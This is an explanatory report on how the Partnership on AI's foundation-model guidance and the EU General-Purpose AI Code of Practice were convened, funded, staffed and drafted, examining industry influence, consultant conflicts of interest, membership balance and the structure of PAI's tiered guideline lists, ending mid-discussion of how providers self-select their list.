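# How multistakeholder bodies write voluntary safety protocols for frontier AI

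## What these bodies and protocols are

A voluntary AI safety protocol is a written set of practices for developing and releasing AI models safely. Developers have no legal duty to adopt it. Some companies write their own protocols, and some agree on them with a government. Others work through a multistakeholder body, a standing organisation or temporary process in which companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments write rules or guidance together.

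Two efforts of this last kind have left a detailed public record. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit membership body that large technology companies founded in 2016, produced its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment (the PAI Guidance) between 2022 and 2024. The European Commission has overseen the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) since 2024. In both cases, companies helped to shape the text that was meant to change their conduct, and could then decide whether to follow it. Supporters see this as a quick way to get workable rules, while critics suspect that the companies end up writing their own rules.

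### Models, providers and participants

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can build many applications on it. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama are examples. EU law calls such models "general-purpose AI". The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, reproduces the legal definition in *General-purpose AI models*. Under that definition, the model has "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

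A model provider is an organisation that trains a foundation model and releases it or offers access to it. OpenAI provides GPT-4, and a company that builds a tutoring app on GPT-4 is a downstream developer. Some providers keep the model on their own servers and sell access. Others publish its weights, the trained model's numerical parameters, so that anyone can run it. Publishing the weights is hard to undo. The Partnership on AI notes in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that the provider can then no longer shut down the systems that other people build with them.

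"Frontier model" is a looser term. It generally means a foundation model at or beyond the most advanced capabilities of its time, but drafters have defined it differently. PAI reserved its frontier tier for models that "significantly advance capabilities" compared with the current state of the art, and put GPT-4 and ChatGPT one tier lower. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 also included models that match the most advanced ones, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI governance documents. Under the Seoul wording, GPT-4 would have been a frontier model in October 2023, when PAI published its tiers. EU law instead uses the category of models with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class once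 its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetical steps). These differences matter because both PAI and the EU attach different practices to different classes of model.

Civil society here means non-profit groups outside government and business, such as rights organisations, consumer groups and policy institutes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had a representative on the PAI committee that guided the drafting.

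Critics use the term "capture" when regulated firms' influence lastingly bends rules meant to serve the public towards the firms' own interests. A textbook example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes for forty years until the 1978 reforms and let no new airline become a major carrier in that time. By this definition, a company's taking part in drafting is not capture unless the rules shift towards the firms' interests and stay that way.

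### Why AI rules took this form

Companies at first decided privately whether to release their models. In 2019 OpenAI judged its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Within a few years companies were releasing far stronger models, and VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs* called the judgement arbitrary either way. The article covered an attempt at a more regular approach, a joint set of best practices for deploying language models that Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs wrote and published in 2022. Anthropic, Google's cloud business and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown endorsed it.

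Companies also held most of the technical knowledge. The PAI Guidance later asked providers to publish a "key ingredient list" for each model, including computing power, architecture and the approach to training data, along with the methods and results of safety tests, presumably because outsiders did not already have this information. Anyone who wanted to write detailed rules for these models therefore needed either the companies' cooperation or the legal power to compel disclosure. In 2023, no legislature in the United States or the EU had created such a power for foundation models.

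The EU was closest to having a law, but the first draft of its AI Act left out general-purpose models, as Smuha points out in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. They were added only after generative AI had spread. The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them for new models a year later and, under the schedule in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), will gain it for models already on the market in August 2027. The first of these enforcement dates, reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), came nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, whereas PAI published its guidance within eleven months of the launch.

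Drafting is not always quick, though. *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, the legal basis for the EU Code, set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text came out more than two months late, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

In spring 2023, the Partnership on AI (PAI) made the case for voluntary rules in *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*. It argued that because there was no agreement on which risks mattered most or how to reduce them, developers needed input from people with different perspectives, and voluntary norms were worth considering "given the full downstream impacts of this technology are not yet known". This is a good argument for a text that is easy to revise, but a weaker one for optional compliance, because regulators can also revise rules and ignorance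 about harms might equally justify more caution.

By July 2023, the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) described PAI's protocols as meant to "complement, not replace" regulation. When the Partnership on AI (2023) released the guidance that October, the ACLU's Esha Bhandari, a member of the steering committee, praised it as a critical contribution but said that "we urgently need updated regulation" of harms already documented.

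### Three ways of writing voluntary rules

Companies can form a body without other stakeholders, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did on 26 July 2023 when they launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practices. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists policymakers, academics and civil society among those with whom the Forum would share knowledge. The Forum's *Membership* names Amazon and Meta as members alongside the four founders, and requires firms to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. An advisory board can let outsiders offer their views, but this rule keeps rights groups and universities from joining as members.

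Companies can also make promises to a government. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, do security testing before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reported. By the end of that year 15 companies had made the commitments, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

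The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, were more substantial and covered more countries. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The text contains little about anyone else's role. Signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", they involve civil society, academics and the public in assessing risks.

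Governments still use this route. On 29 September 2026, six companies met at the White House and signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation, though it does call for outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

The multistakeholder approach includes civil society and academics in the drafting. PAI drew on a network of more than 100 partner organisations. Nearly 1,000 people, including model providers, academics and civil society groups, attended the opening meeting for the EU Code, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The EU case is partly a hybrid because a public authority convened it. The law also gives participants different roles. Under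 Article 56, the authority may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations and academics "may support the process".

The same companies take part in all three routes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, made the White House and Seoul commitments, advised PAI on its guidance, and are listed as signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Civil society groups helped with drafting in only one of the three. A company that finds a multistakeholder text too demanding can point to its promises elsewhere, which gives it some bargaining power before drafting begins.

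### With and without a law behind the text

No law requires providers to follow the PAI Guidance, and following it gives them no legal status. Any influence it has comes from reputation, customers and the chance that legislators will borrow its wording.

The EU Code rests on binding duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in their July 2026 wording. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, but companies can choose how to prove compliance. Signatories may do so by adhering to the Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses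 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* summarises the opinion in which the Commission found the Code adequate for this purpose.

A company that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

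A company that persuades PAI to drop a demanding sentence gains little, because it was free to ignore the sentence anyway. If it gets the same sentence cut from the EU Code, it lowers the standard by which a regulator will judge it, and probably its competitors too. Companies therefore have more reason to press hard over the EU Code, and civil society groups have more reason to resist.

### Steps and dates

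With or without a law, a process of this kind goes through six steps, some of which overlap or recur.

1. Convene. An organisation starts the process, picks the participants and controls the text. PAI was the convener of its own guidance; for the EU Code it was the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.
2. Draft. A small group turns discussion into text. Independent experts did this for the EU Code, with four working groups on subjects that the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists, from copyright to the governance of systemic risk.
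3. Consult providers. The convener holds provider workshops, drafting meetings with model providers that may or may not admit other participants. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) offered companies these sessions in addition to their place in the working groups.
4. Revise. The drafters collect comments and rewrite. Feedback led PAI to extend its guidance to companies that adapt or host other firms' models, as the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) explains. The EU experts had reached a third draft by the time of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).
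5. Sign. Companies declare publicly that they will follow the text.
6. Check. Someone finds out whether they do. The AI Office can now demand answers, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes its first formal use of that power. PAI, as a private non-profit, has no such power.

| Date | Process | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
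| December 2022 | PAI Guidance | PAI forms its steering committee on AI safety | Partnership on AI |
| April 2023 | PAI Guidance | Dozens of experts meet to begin the protocols | Partnership on AI |
| 24 October 2023 | PAI Guidance | PAI releases the first version for comment, until 15 January 2024 | Partnership on AI |
| 30 September 2024 | EU Code | Opening meeting of all participants | European Commission |
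| 23 October 2024 | EU Code | First provider workshop | European Audiovisual Observatory |
| 14 November 2024 | EU Code | First draft | European Audiovisual Observatory |
| November 2024 | PAI Guidance | PAI publishes the expanded guidance | Partnership on AI |
| 19 December 2024 | EU Code | Second draft | European Commission |
| 11 March 2025 | EU Code | Third draft | European Commission |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code | Final text | European Commission |
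| 1 August 2025 | EU Code | Commission opinion finds the Code adequate | CADE |
| 2 August 2025 | EU Code | The Act's duties for model providers begin to apply | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | EU Code | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | Mätzler |
| 24 August 2026 | EU Code | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Mätzler |

PAI worked on its guidance for about ten months before releasing a full version to the public. The EU experts published a first draft within seven weeks of their opening meeting and two more before the final text, so outsiders can compare the four versions and look for what the companies gained or lost. PAI also took part in the EU process, as it describes in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, but the AI Office chose the participants there, whereas PAI had chosen them for its own guidance.

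## Choosing the convener, the money and the members

Before anyone drafts a voluntary protocol, someone has to start the process, find the money, choose a drafter and invite members. These choices limit what later meetings can achieve, because a group without a seat often learns of a sentence only after others have agreed on it. They are also better documented than the meetings, in grants, contracts and lists of names. PAI began with company grants and had its own staff write the draft, while the AI Office used public money and had outside experts write it. Critics complained that both were too close to the technology companies.

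### Who starts the process

According to VentureBeat, the companies that founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in September 2016 included Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. PAI's annual report for 2020 describes it as set up jointly by representatives of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions. Both accounts may be true, but according to the report, PAI's original multi-year grants came from the same six companies and Google's laboratory DeepMind, so it depended on their money from the start.

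A convener of this kind can move early. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, PAI already had staff, a network of partners and working relationships with several leading laboratories, and it did not need a legislature's permission to begin. Five months later, IBM co-hosted the workshop that formally opened the project. Companies also have less reason to stay away from a body they helped build.

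The same freedom lets a convener avoid awkward subjects. In October 2020 PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that PAI had neither produced research nor formed a steering committee on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A committee of the US House of Representatives had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and all four had funded PAI's start. PAI did have an initiative on sharing AI's economic gains more widely, and a young organisation has to neglect most subjects. But its funders had an obvious interest in avoiding the subject of corporate power.

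The AI Office had much less choice, since the AI Act told it which duties a code should cover. A public convener also has leverage over companies that PAI lacked, because a provider that stays out of the drafting must still obey the law. But it is exposed to political pressure. While the experts were drafting the Code, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing it (Euronews, 2025). In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised it a week earlier, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Both groups oppose corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders, but they also obtained confidential lobbying papers.

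### Who pays

A sensible argument for company funding is that the businesses that profit from the models pay to make them safer, and that a body can hire staff before any public budget exists. But staff who depend on next year's grant may avoid a recommendation that would lose it, even if no one asks them to.

PAI's founding grants show that it had reason to worry about this in its first years. They are weaker evidence about 2023, when it wrote its guidance, because an organisation's income can change a lot in seven years. US charities like PAI must make their tax returns public but can usually leave out donors' names, so outsiders depend on PAI's own disclosures to learn how much each company gives. The split between companies matters as well as the total, because a body that takes a tenth of its income from each of ten companies can risk annoying any one of them, though perhaps not all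 ten at once over a rule that they all dislike.

Public money removes the need to please a corporate donor, but it does not give participants equal resources. Civil society organisations often had one or two people to follow the whole EU process. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. That may be an exaggeration, but a large difference in staff would matter even if each side had the same number of seats. A convener can narrow the gap by paying small organisations for their time, though this makes them depend on the convener.

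### Who holds the pen

PAI's staff drafted its guidance through workshops and meetings with a Working Group drawn from companies, policy institutes and academia. Madhulika Srikumar, PAI's lead for AI safety, ran the project. Having staff write the text keeps it consistent and makes somebody answerable for it. It also means that the drafters work under the organisation's board, and technology companies were prominent on PAI's board.

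The Partnership on AI (PAI) published endorsements from five sitting board members with the guidance. In 2023 the board's chair, Jerremy Holland, worked at Apple. One vice-chair, Joelle Pineau, was a vice president at Meta, and another, Jatin Aythora, was a research director at the BBC. The other two were Francesca Rossi of IBM and Lama Nachman of Intel. Four of the five came from technology companies, but PAI may have picked the best-known names, and the rest of the board may have been more mixed.

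The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to chair the EU Code's working groups and write its text (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Outside experts' careers usually don't depend on the companies or the convener, so it is harder for either to dictate a clause. But these experts had to work through comments from hundreds of organisations in a few months, and they needed help.

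The AI Office hired that help from a consortium of two consultancies, the French firm Wavestone and the Italian firm Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium managed relations with participants and collected questions to prepare for meetings. It would also review or summarise written comments before drafters used them. An expert short of time may read only the summaries, so whoever writes them can make an objection look central or marginal.

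### The complaint about the consultants

All three contractors had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French firms adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Earlier accounts had said that Wavestone had no model providers as clients. That could be literally true, since a partner may earn its fees from Microsoft's customers, but the partner still gains when Microsoft sells more.

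Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself "a key partner" of technology providers including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year for access to task forces and a say in research priorities. At those rates, the five companies would pay CEPS at most €150,000 a year in total before tax, which is probably much less than a large consultancy can earn from installing their products.

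The Commission's tender ruled out "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that a consultancy with a vested commercial interest fails this test and that the Commission should have rejected it. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa whom they consulted, was more cautious. He said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties do not "necessarily and automatically" create a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was not illegal, but that the ties could compromise the consultants and might be a political or democratic problem.

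Demmke wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had judged them acceptable or checked independently for conflicts. The Commission had not replied to the investigators by the time they published, Wavestone declined to answer, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

In June 2025 the two groups turned to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU administration. They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). This matters because the Ombudsman can open an inquiry only if the complainant has first tried to resolve the matter with the institution, according to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*. The complaint has no known outcome, so the conflict of interest remains an allegation.

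Earlier cases give some idea of how an Ombudsman might approach it. In November 2020 Anjinho's predecessor, Emily O'Reilly, criticised the Commission's checks before it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervisors could consider environmental and social factors, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. She found that the Commission had not done enough to exclude legitimate doubts. The EU has since changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. In another case, the Commission ended a contract because people might see the outcome as biased, and the Ombudsman then saw no need for further inquiries.

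O'Reilly's test was stricter than the one Demmke applied, since reasonable doubt about a contractor was enough for criticism. By that standard, the ties of Wavestone and Intellera at least called for an explanation. But a ruling would probably have come too late to affect the text, because the final Code came out about five weeks after the complaint. The Ombudsman also works through proposals, which EU institutions may decline. In 2024 they cooperated satisfactorily in 72% of instances.

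### Who gets a seat

More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in the AI Office's process, and the Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. The 1,000 participants in press accounts are presumably individuals, with several from some organisations. The AI Act did not require such broad participation, since it allows civil society to take part but does not oblige the Office to include it.

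Open admission brings in knowledge that a convener might not think to look for, such as how authors find out whether a company has used their books. It also leaves fewer groups feeling unfairly excluded. But 400 organisations are too many to debate a clause together, and most end up listening. That debate needs a small group, and somebody has to choose its members and be able to defend the choice.

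PAI combined a wider circle of more than 40 institutions with a small Working Group. The Working Group's published list has 15 names, including two from PAI.

| Working Group members | Organisations | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Companies behind PAI's original grants | Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | 6 |
| Other companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Policy institutes and academia | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Centre for the Governance of AI, The Future Society | 5 |
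| Convener's staff | Partnership on AI | 2 |

Companies therefore held eight of the 13 non-staff seats (62%) in the group that worked most closely on the text. If Google and DeepMind count as one company, the figure is seven of 12. Amazon was the only original funder without a seat. Industry had a much smaller share of PAI's overall membership, with 17 of the 98 partners in 2020. Another 52 were non-profits, 26 were academic and three were from the media.

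Some of this has an innocent explanation. PAI wrote the guidance for model providers, whose employees knew best which practices were feasible. That explains the presence of OpenAI and Anthropic better than the absence of any organisation that mainly defends people's rights or represents consumers or workers.

PAI's Safety Critical AI Steering Committee, which guided the drafting, included people from Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta, as well as the ACLU and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that works on technology and society. All four companies also had someone in the Working Group, but the ACLU and the Omidyar Network did not. These two may have had more influence than this suggests, since Wafa Ben-Hassine, the Omidyar Network's member, credited the committee itself with developing the guidance and praised the process as collaborative.

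A head count like this can show which kinds of organisation were missing and which had an early chance to object, but not who persuaded whom. PAI describes workshops and meetings but doesn't mention votes, and in a group that works by consensus, one member can block a sentence as easily as eight can. Members of the same category may also disagree. A company that publishes its model weights and one that sells access from its own servers may want opposite rules, and an academic may side with either.

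The EU numbers are misleading in the other direction. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since only about 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were on the reported list for the provider workshops. But those companies had meetings with the chairs that the others could not attend, and Corporate Europe Observatory considered that access far more valuable than numbers. Kroet notes that the Commission denied that technology companies had greater access.

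Even counting the participants requires a list of names. VentureBeat observed in 2020 that PAI published its membership but rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its staff's policy papers, so the 2023 list was an improvement. In the EU process, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names that appeared on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards, hoping to find allies. Small organisations need such a list more than large companies with established lobbying networks do.

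A similar dispute has arisen over the technical standards that will support the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC do not have to disclose who works on the standards, and do not publish minutes. A civil society organisation complained about this and about the balance of interests represented. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

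### Speaking for oneself or for an employer

PAI lists each Working Group member beside an employer, but adds that nobody should read the guidance as representing the views of "the individual contributors or organizations". Because members speak only for themselves, an engineer can admit that a safety test is weak without first asking her company's lawyers, and a researcher at a policy institute can accept a compromise that the institute would never endorse. The disclaimer also protects civil society members from having a company cite their presence as approval.

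When members serve as individuals, the published protocol can look as if their employers have committed to it. OpenAI and Meta each had an employee in the group, and PAI could display their names, although neither company had thereby agreed to do anything. Members who represent their employers need a mandate and will speak more guardedly, but the employers will find it harder to disown the result.

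One person can also hold several roles. Holland chaired PAI's board while working for Apple, which has an interest in AI rules, and he contributed to the text that he praised. PAI lists him under Apple in the Working Group. In the endorsements, he appears as PAI's board chair, with no mention of Apple, and says that the "collaborative process" impressed him. A reader who saw only the endorsement could have thought him more detached than he was. This doesn't show that he pushed Apple's interests, and directors of membership bodies commonly work for members.

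The AI Office mixed the two models: organisations took part under their own names, while the 13 chairs and vice-chairs served as independent experts. The Commission publishes declarations of interests from members of its registered expert groups. A convener could collect and publish the same declarations from everyone who drafts a code or summarises comments on it, including contractors. This would answer most of Demmke's question before anyone had to file a complaint, though it would not remove a conflict of interest.

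### Leaving and staying

Participants in an EU process who object to the convener's choices can complain to the Ombudsman or request documents under EU law. Neither option is available against PAI, which is a private organisation. Its members can argue and, if that fails, leave. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, left in October 2020 after about a year as a member.

Access Now had joined hoping to help create and enforce accountability mechanisms for harms to human rights, and it thought civil society partners could make the results more impartial. But it warned at the time that ethical principles were "only a first step" and needed binding safeguards alongside them.

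In its letter resigning from the Partnership on AI (PAI), Access Now wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI. It had not found that PAI had changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

Access Now's second complaint was that PAI's members had "radically differing views", and that the lack of consensus led PAI to publish work that was of no use for Access Now's priorities. Access Now preferred human rights impact assessments and red lines to an approach based on ethics or risk. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. PAI had produced an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Access Now concluded that PAI's work could not be brought into line with its own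 positions.

These complaints need different remedies. If companies ignore what a body publishes, the convener needs commitments that somebody can check, not stronger wording. The convener could publish majority positions or let members record their dissent if the need for consensus weakens the wording. Access Now might have foreseen the second problem, since a joint call for a ban on facial recognition was never likely when PAI's members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors of the technology.

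In reply to the first complaint, Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had run programmes for only two years and that changing industry practice through a multistakeholder process "takes a lot of time to accomplish". She said that corporate members had already made some incremental choices because of their engagement with PAI, and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a PAI-led challenge to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos). She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies involved.

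This defence is weak, because a company can join a research challenge without changing how it builds or sells anything, and nobody outside PAI could check the unnamed cases. But a year is a short time to judge whether a body can change some of the world's largest companies, and Access Now gave no specific examples of firms refusing to change.

On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always best placed to take a stance. It did take one in April 2020, when it published a paper opposing the US government's use of PATTERN, an algorithm that scores prisoners' risk of rearrest, to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. PAI may have been better placed to judge that tool because it had already worked on algorithms in criminal justice. But opposing a government algorithm also threatened its corporate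 members' interests less than opposing a product that two of them sold would have. The public record is consistent with both explanations, and both may be true.

Other critics of facial recognition stayed. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation led or supported campaigns for bans while they were PAI members. They could pursue a ban in city councils and state legislatures while using PAI for other purposes. Andrea Dehlendorf of United for Respect, a workers' organisation, called one of PAI's steering committees "a valuable forum" for debating AI's effects on workers and the economy. PAI chose that quotation for its annual report, so it is evidence of one member's reasons but not that members were generally satisfied.

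Civil society groups had a stronger reason to stay in the EU process, where a weak text could become the standard a regulator applies. One representative, speaking anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory, feared that staying allowed others to "rubber stamp" the result, but saw "a real risk that the bare minimums are lowered if we're not there". Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and false information from language models, walked out.

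## Writing the draft

A group that stays in the process still has to turn its concerns into sentences that a company can act on. Small choices of wording, such as whether to write "establish" or "consider", determine how much a company is asked to do. The PAI Guidance of October 2023 is a good example of these choices because PAI published both a summary document and an online tool that gives each company its own list of practices. The lists detail what a careful company would do, but the company decides which list applies to it and, for most practices, whether it has done enough.

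### Types, guidelines and practices

PAI's drafters tailored the guidelines to the type of model and how its provider plans to release it. The provider enters both in an online tool, which returns the guidelines for that combination.

The Partnership on AI distinguishes three types of model. Specialised models do a narrow task, such as composing music, and have little potential for harm. Advanced models include chatbots, image generators, and narrow models for high-risk fields such as biology. Frontier models go well beyond the best existing ones.

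There are four types of release. In an open release, the provider publishes the weights. In a restricted release, people use the model through an interface that the provider controls. A research release demonstrates a technique or an experimental model that would need much more work before commercial use. In closed development, only the provider's staff and a few outside testers can use the model.

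The 22 guidelines fall into four groups. Five cover research and development, six cover the period before release, and four cover the period after it. The remaining seven, grouped under "societal impact", apply throughout a model's life and cover subjects such as human rights and the environment. Each guideline has a one-sentence aim, followed by practices. Baseline practices are the suggested minimum for meeting the guideline, and recommended practices go further. For example, one guideline practice is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For a frontier model behind a restricted interface, the baseline includes commissioning independent experts, and working with other organisations to improve the methods is a recommended practice.

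The tool returns this many guidelines for each combination:

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Research | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | no list | 22 | 13 | 8 |

For an open frontier model, PAI suggests an approach instead of giving a list: providers begin with staged releases and restricted access, and consider publishing the weights only after they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

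In its summary document, the Partnership on AI (PAI) describes the guidelines as more extensive for "more capable models and more available release types". The number of guidelines mostly grows with capability, but not always with availability. An open specialised model has one fewer guideline than a restricted one, and advanced models have 19 either way, although nobody can recall an open model. The open specialised list omits the guideline on inspection by third parties. PAI may have thought it unnecessary when anyone can download the weights, but the guideline also covers training data, which can't be read from the weights.

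### The map of risks

PAI also mapped the risks it wanted the guidelines to address. One axis separates model risks, which come from the foundation model itself (such as a vulnerability to attack), from application risks, which arise when people build products with the model or misuse it (such as for fraud). The other axis separates known risks, which people have identified and understand reasonably well, from speculative ones, which nobody has observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly. The map has 16 entries, from hallucination (confident false statements) and hate speech to instructions for making bioweapons.

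The distinction between model and application matters because a provider can change its training data but cannot supervise every product that others build with its model. PAI still gave providers some responsibility for application risks. It asked them, for example, to document safe uses for downstream developers and offer ways to label synthetic media.

A map this broad lets people who worry mainly about discrimination work on the same text as people who worry mainly about bioweapons. According to PAI, Madhulika Srikumar, who led the drafting, said at the launch that the guidance "bridges different outlooks on risks" among AI scientists and ethicists. But the map is little help in setting priorities, because it does not rank risks by likelihood or severity, and a provider's list depends on its answers about model and release, regardless of the risks it faces. The map also has no entry for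 a model that escapes its developers' control. PAI warned that the map was incomplete and would change.

### Two models compared

A start-up that trains a model to compose music and publishes the weights would get ten guidelines from the tool. The start-up should look for new risks, test security, set up risk management, evaluate the model internally, publish the model's main ingredients and test results, document it for downstream developers, build in safeguards, monitor it, treat data workers fairly and open a channel for feedback. The guidelines contain 21 baseline practices, counting each bullet point as one.

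All 22 guidelines and 63 baseline practices apply to a large laboratory that offers a frontier model through a restricted interface. The laboratory should begin with a smaller version and test at each stage. Before development starts, it should write a "pre-systems card" that sets out the planned approach to training data, the tests and the people responsible. Other additions include external evaluation, incident reporting, a policy for withdrawing the model, a human rights assessment, and an assessment of severe effects on jobs.

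The guideline on monitoring appears in both lists, with different practices. It has no baseline practice for the music model, so the start-up can meet the suggested minimum without checking the model after release. PAI recommends only that the start-up "consider lightweight ongoing monitoring" of user feedback, for example by reading comments on the site that hosts the model, and respond if problems arise.

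As baseline practices, the frontier laboratory should set up ongoing monitoring of the model's performance, fairness and misuse, and of the risks from combining it with other models. It should also define how it will detect and respond to problems, including notifying partners and considering whether to restrict or retire the model.

PAI's guidance has no baseline practice for monitoring specialised models because PAI considers them less risky. The difficulty of seeing what people do with an open model on their own computers doesn't explain the omission, since restricted specialised models have no baseline either, even though their providers could watch how people use them, and open advanced models do have one. The release type mainly changes the method of monitoring. The provider of an open advanced model watches public feedback, while the provider of a restricted one can watch the system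 itself.

Even for a frontier model, telling outsiders how the monitoring works and regularly reporting on usage and violations are only recommended practices. Such information is still scarce. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a follow-up to PAI's work, which found that several leading organisations were defining what to share after release, while the rest were slow to share anything. The public still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were.

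Some differences between the lists are hard to defend. The baseline for a restricted music model includes giving outsiders enough information about the model and its data to assess them. The same practice is only recommended for a restricted advanced model, but it is baseline again for a frontier model. The advanced type included GPT-4, Claude and most other well-known commercial models of 2023, so their minimum for transparency was, oddly, weaker than a music generator's. PAI gives no reason for the difference, and the drafters may have overlooked it.

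In the tool's list for closed frontier models, the heading about security appears above the text about pre-systems cards, so the security practices are missing. This is almost certainly a mistake. In a checklist from November 2024, the Partnership on AI restored the security practices but left out the pre-systems card. Eleven overlapping lists are hard for anyone to check, especially an organisation with one person on the project.

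### Who picks the list

The provider answers the tool's questions itself, and PAI does not review the answers. PAI sensibly tells providers to choose the more capable model type when in doubt, but it has no such rule for the release type, which makes more difference. A provider with a restricted frontier model receives three fewer guidelines if it labels the model "advanced", and nine fewer if it instead labels the release "research".

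The research category is also easy to qualify for. PAI describes research releases as restricted and of limited practical use, but a release qualifies if any of three statements applies, and one is that the release is meant to showcase research. A company that publishes an advanced model's weights alongside a scientific paper could claim this category and face ten guidelines instead of 19.

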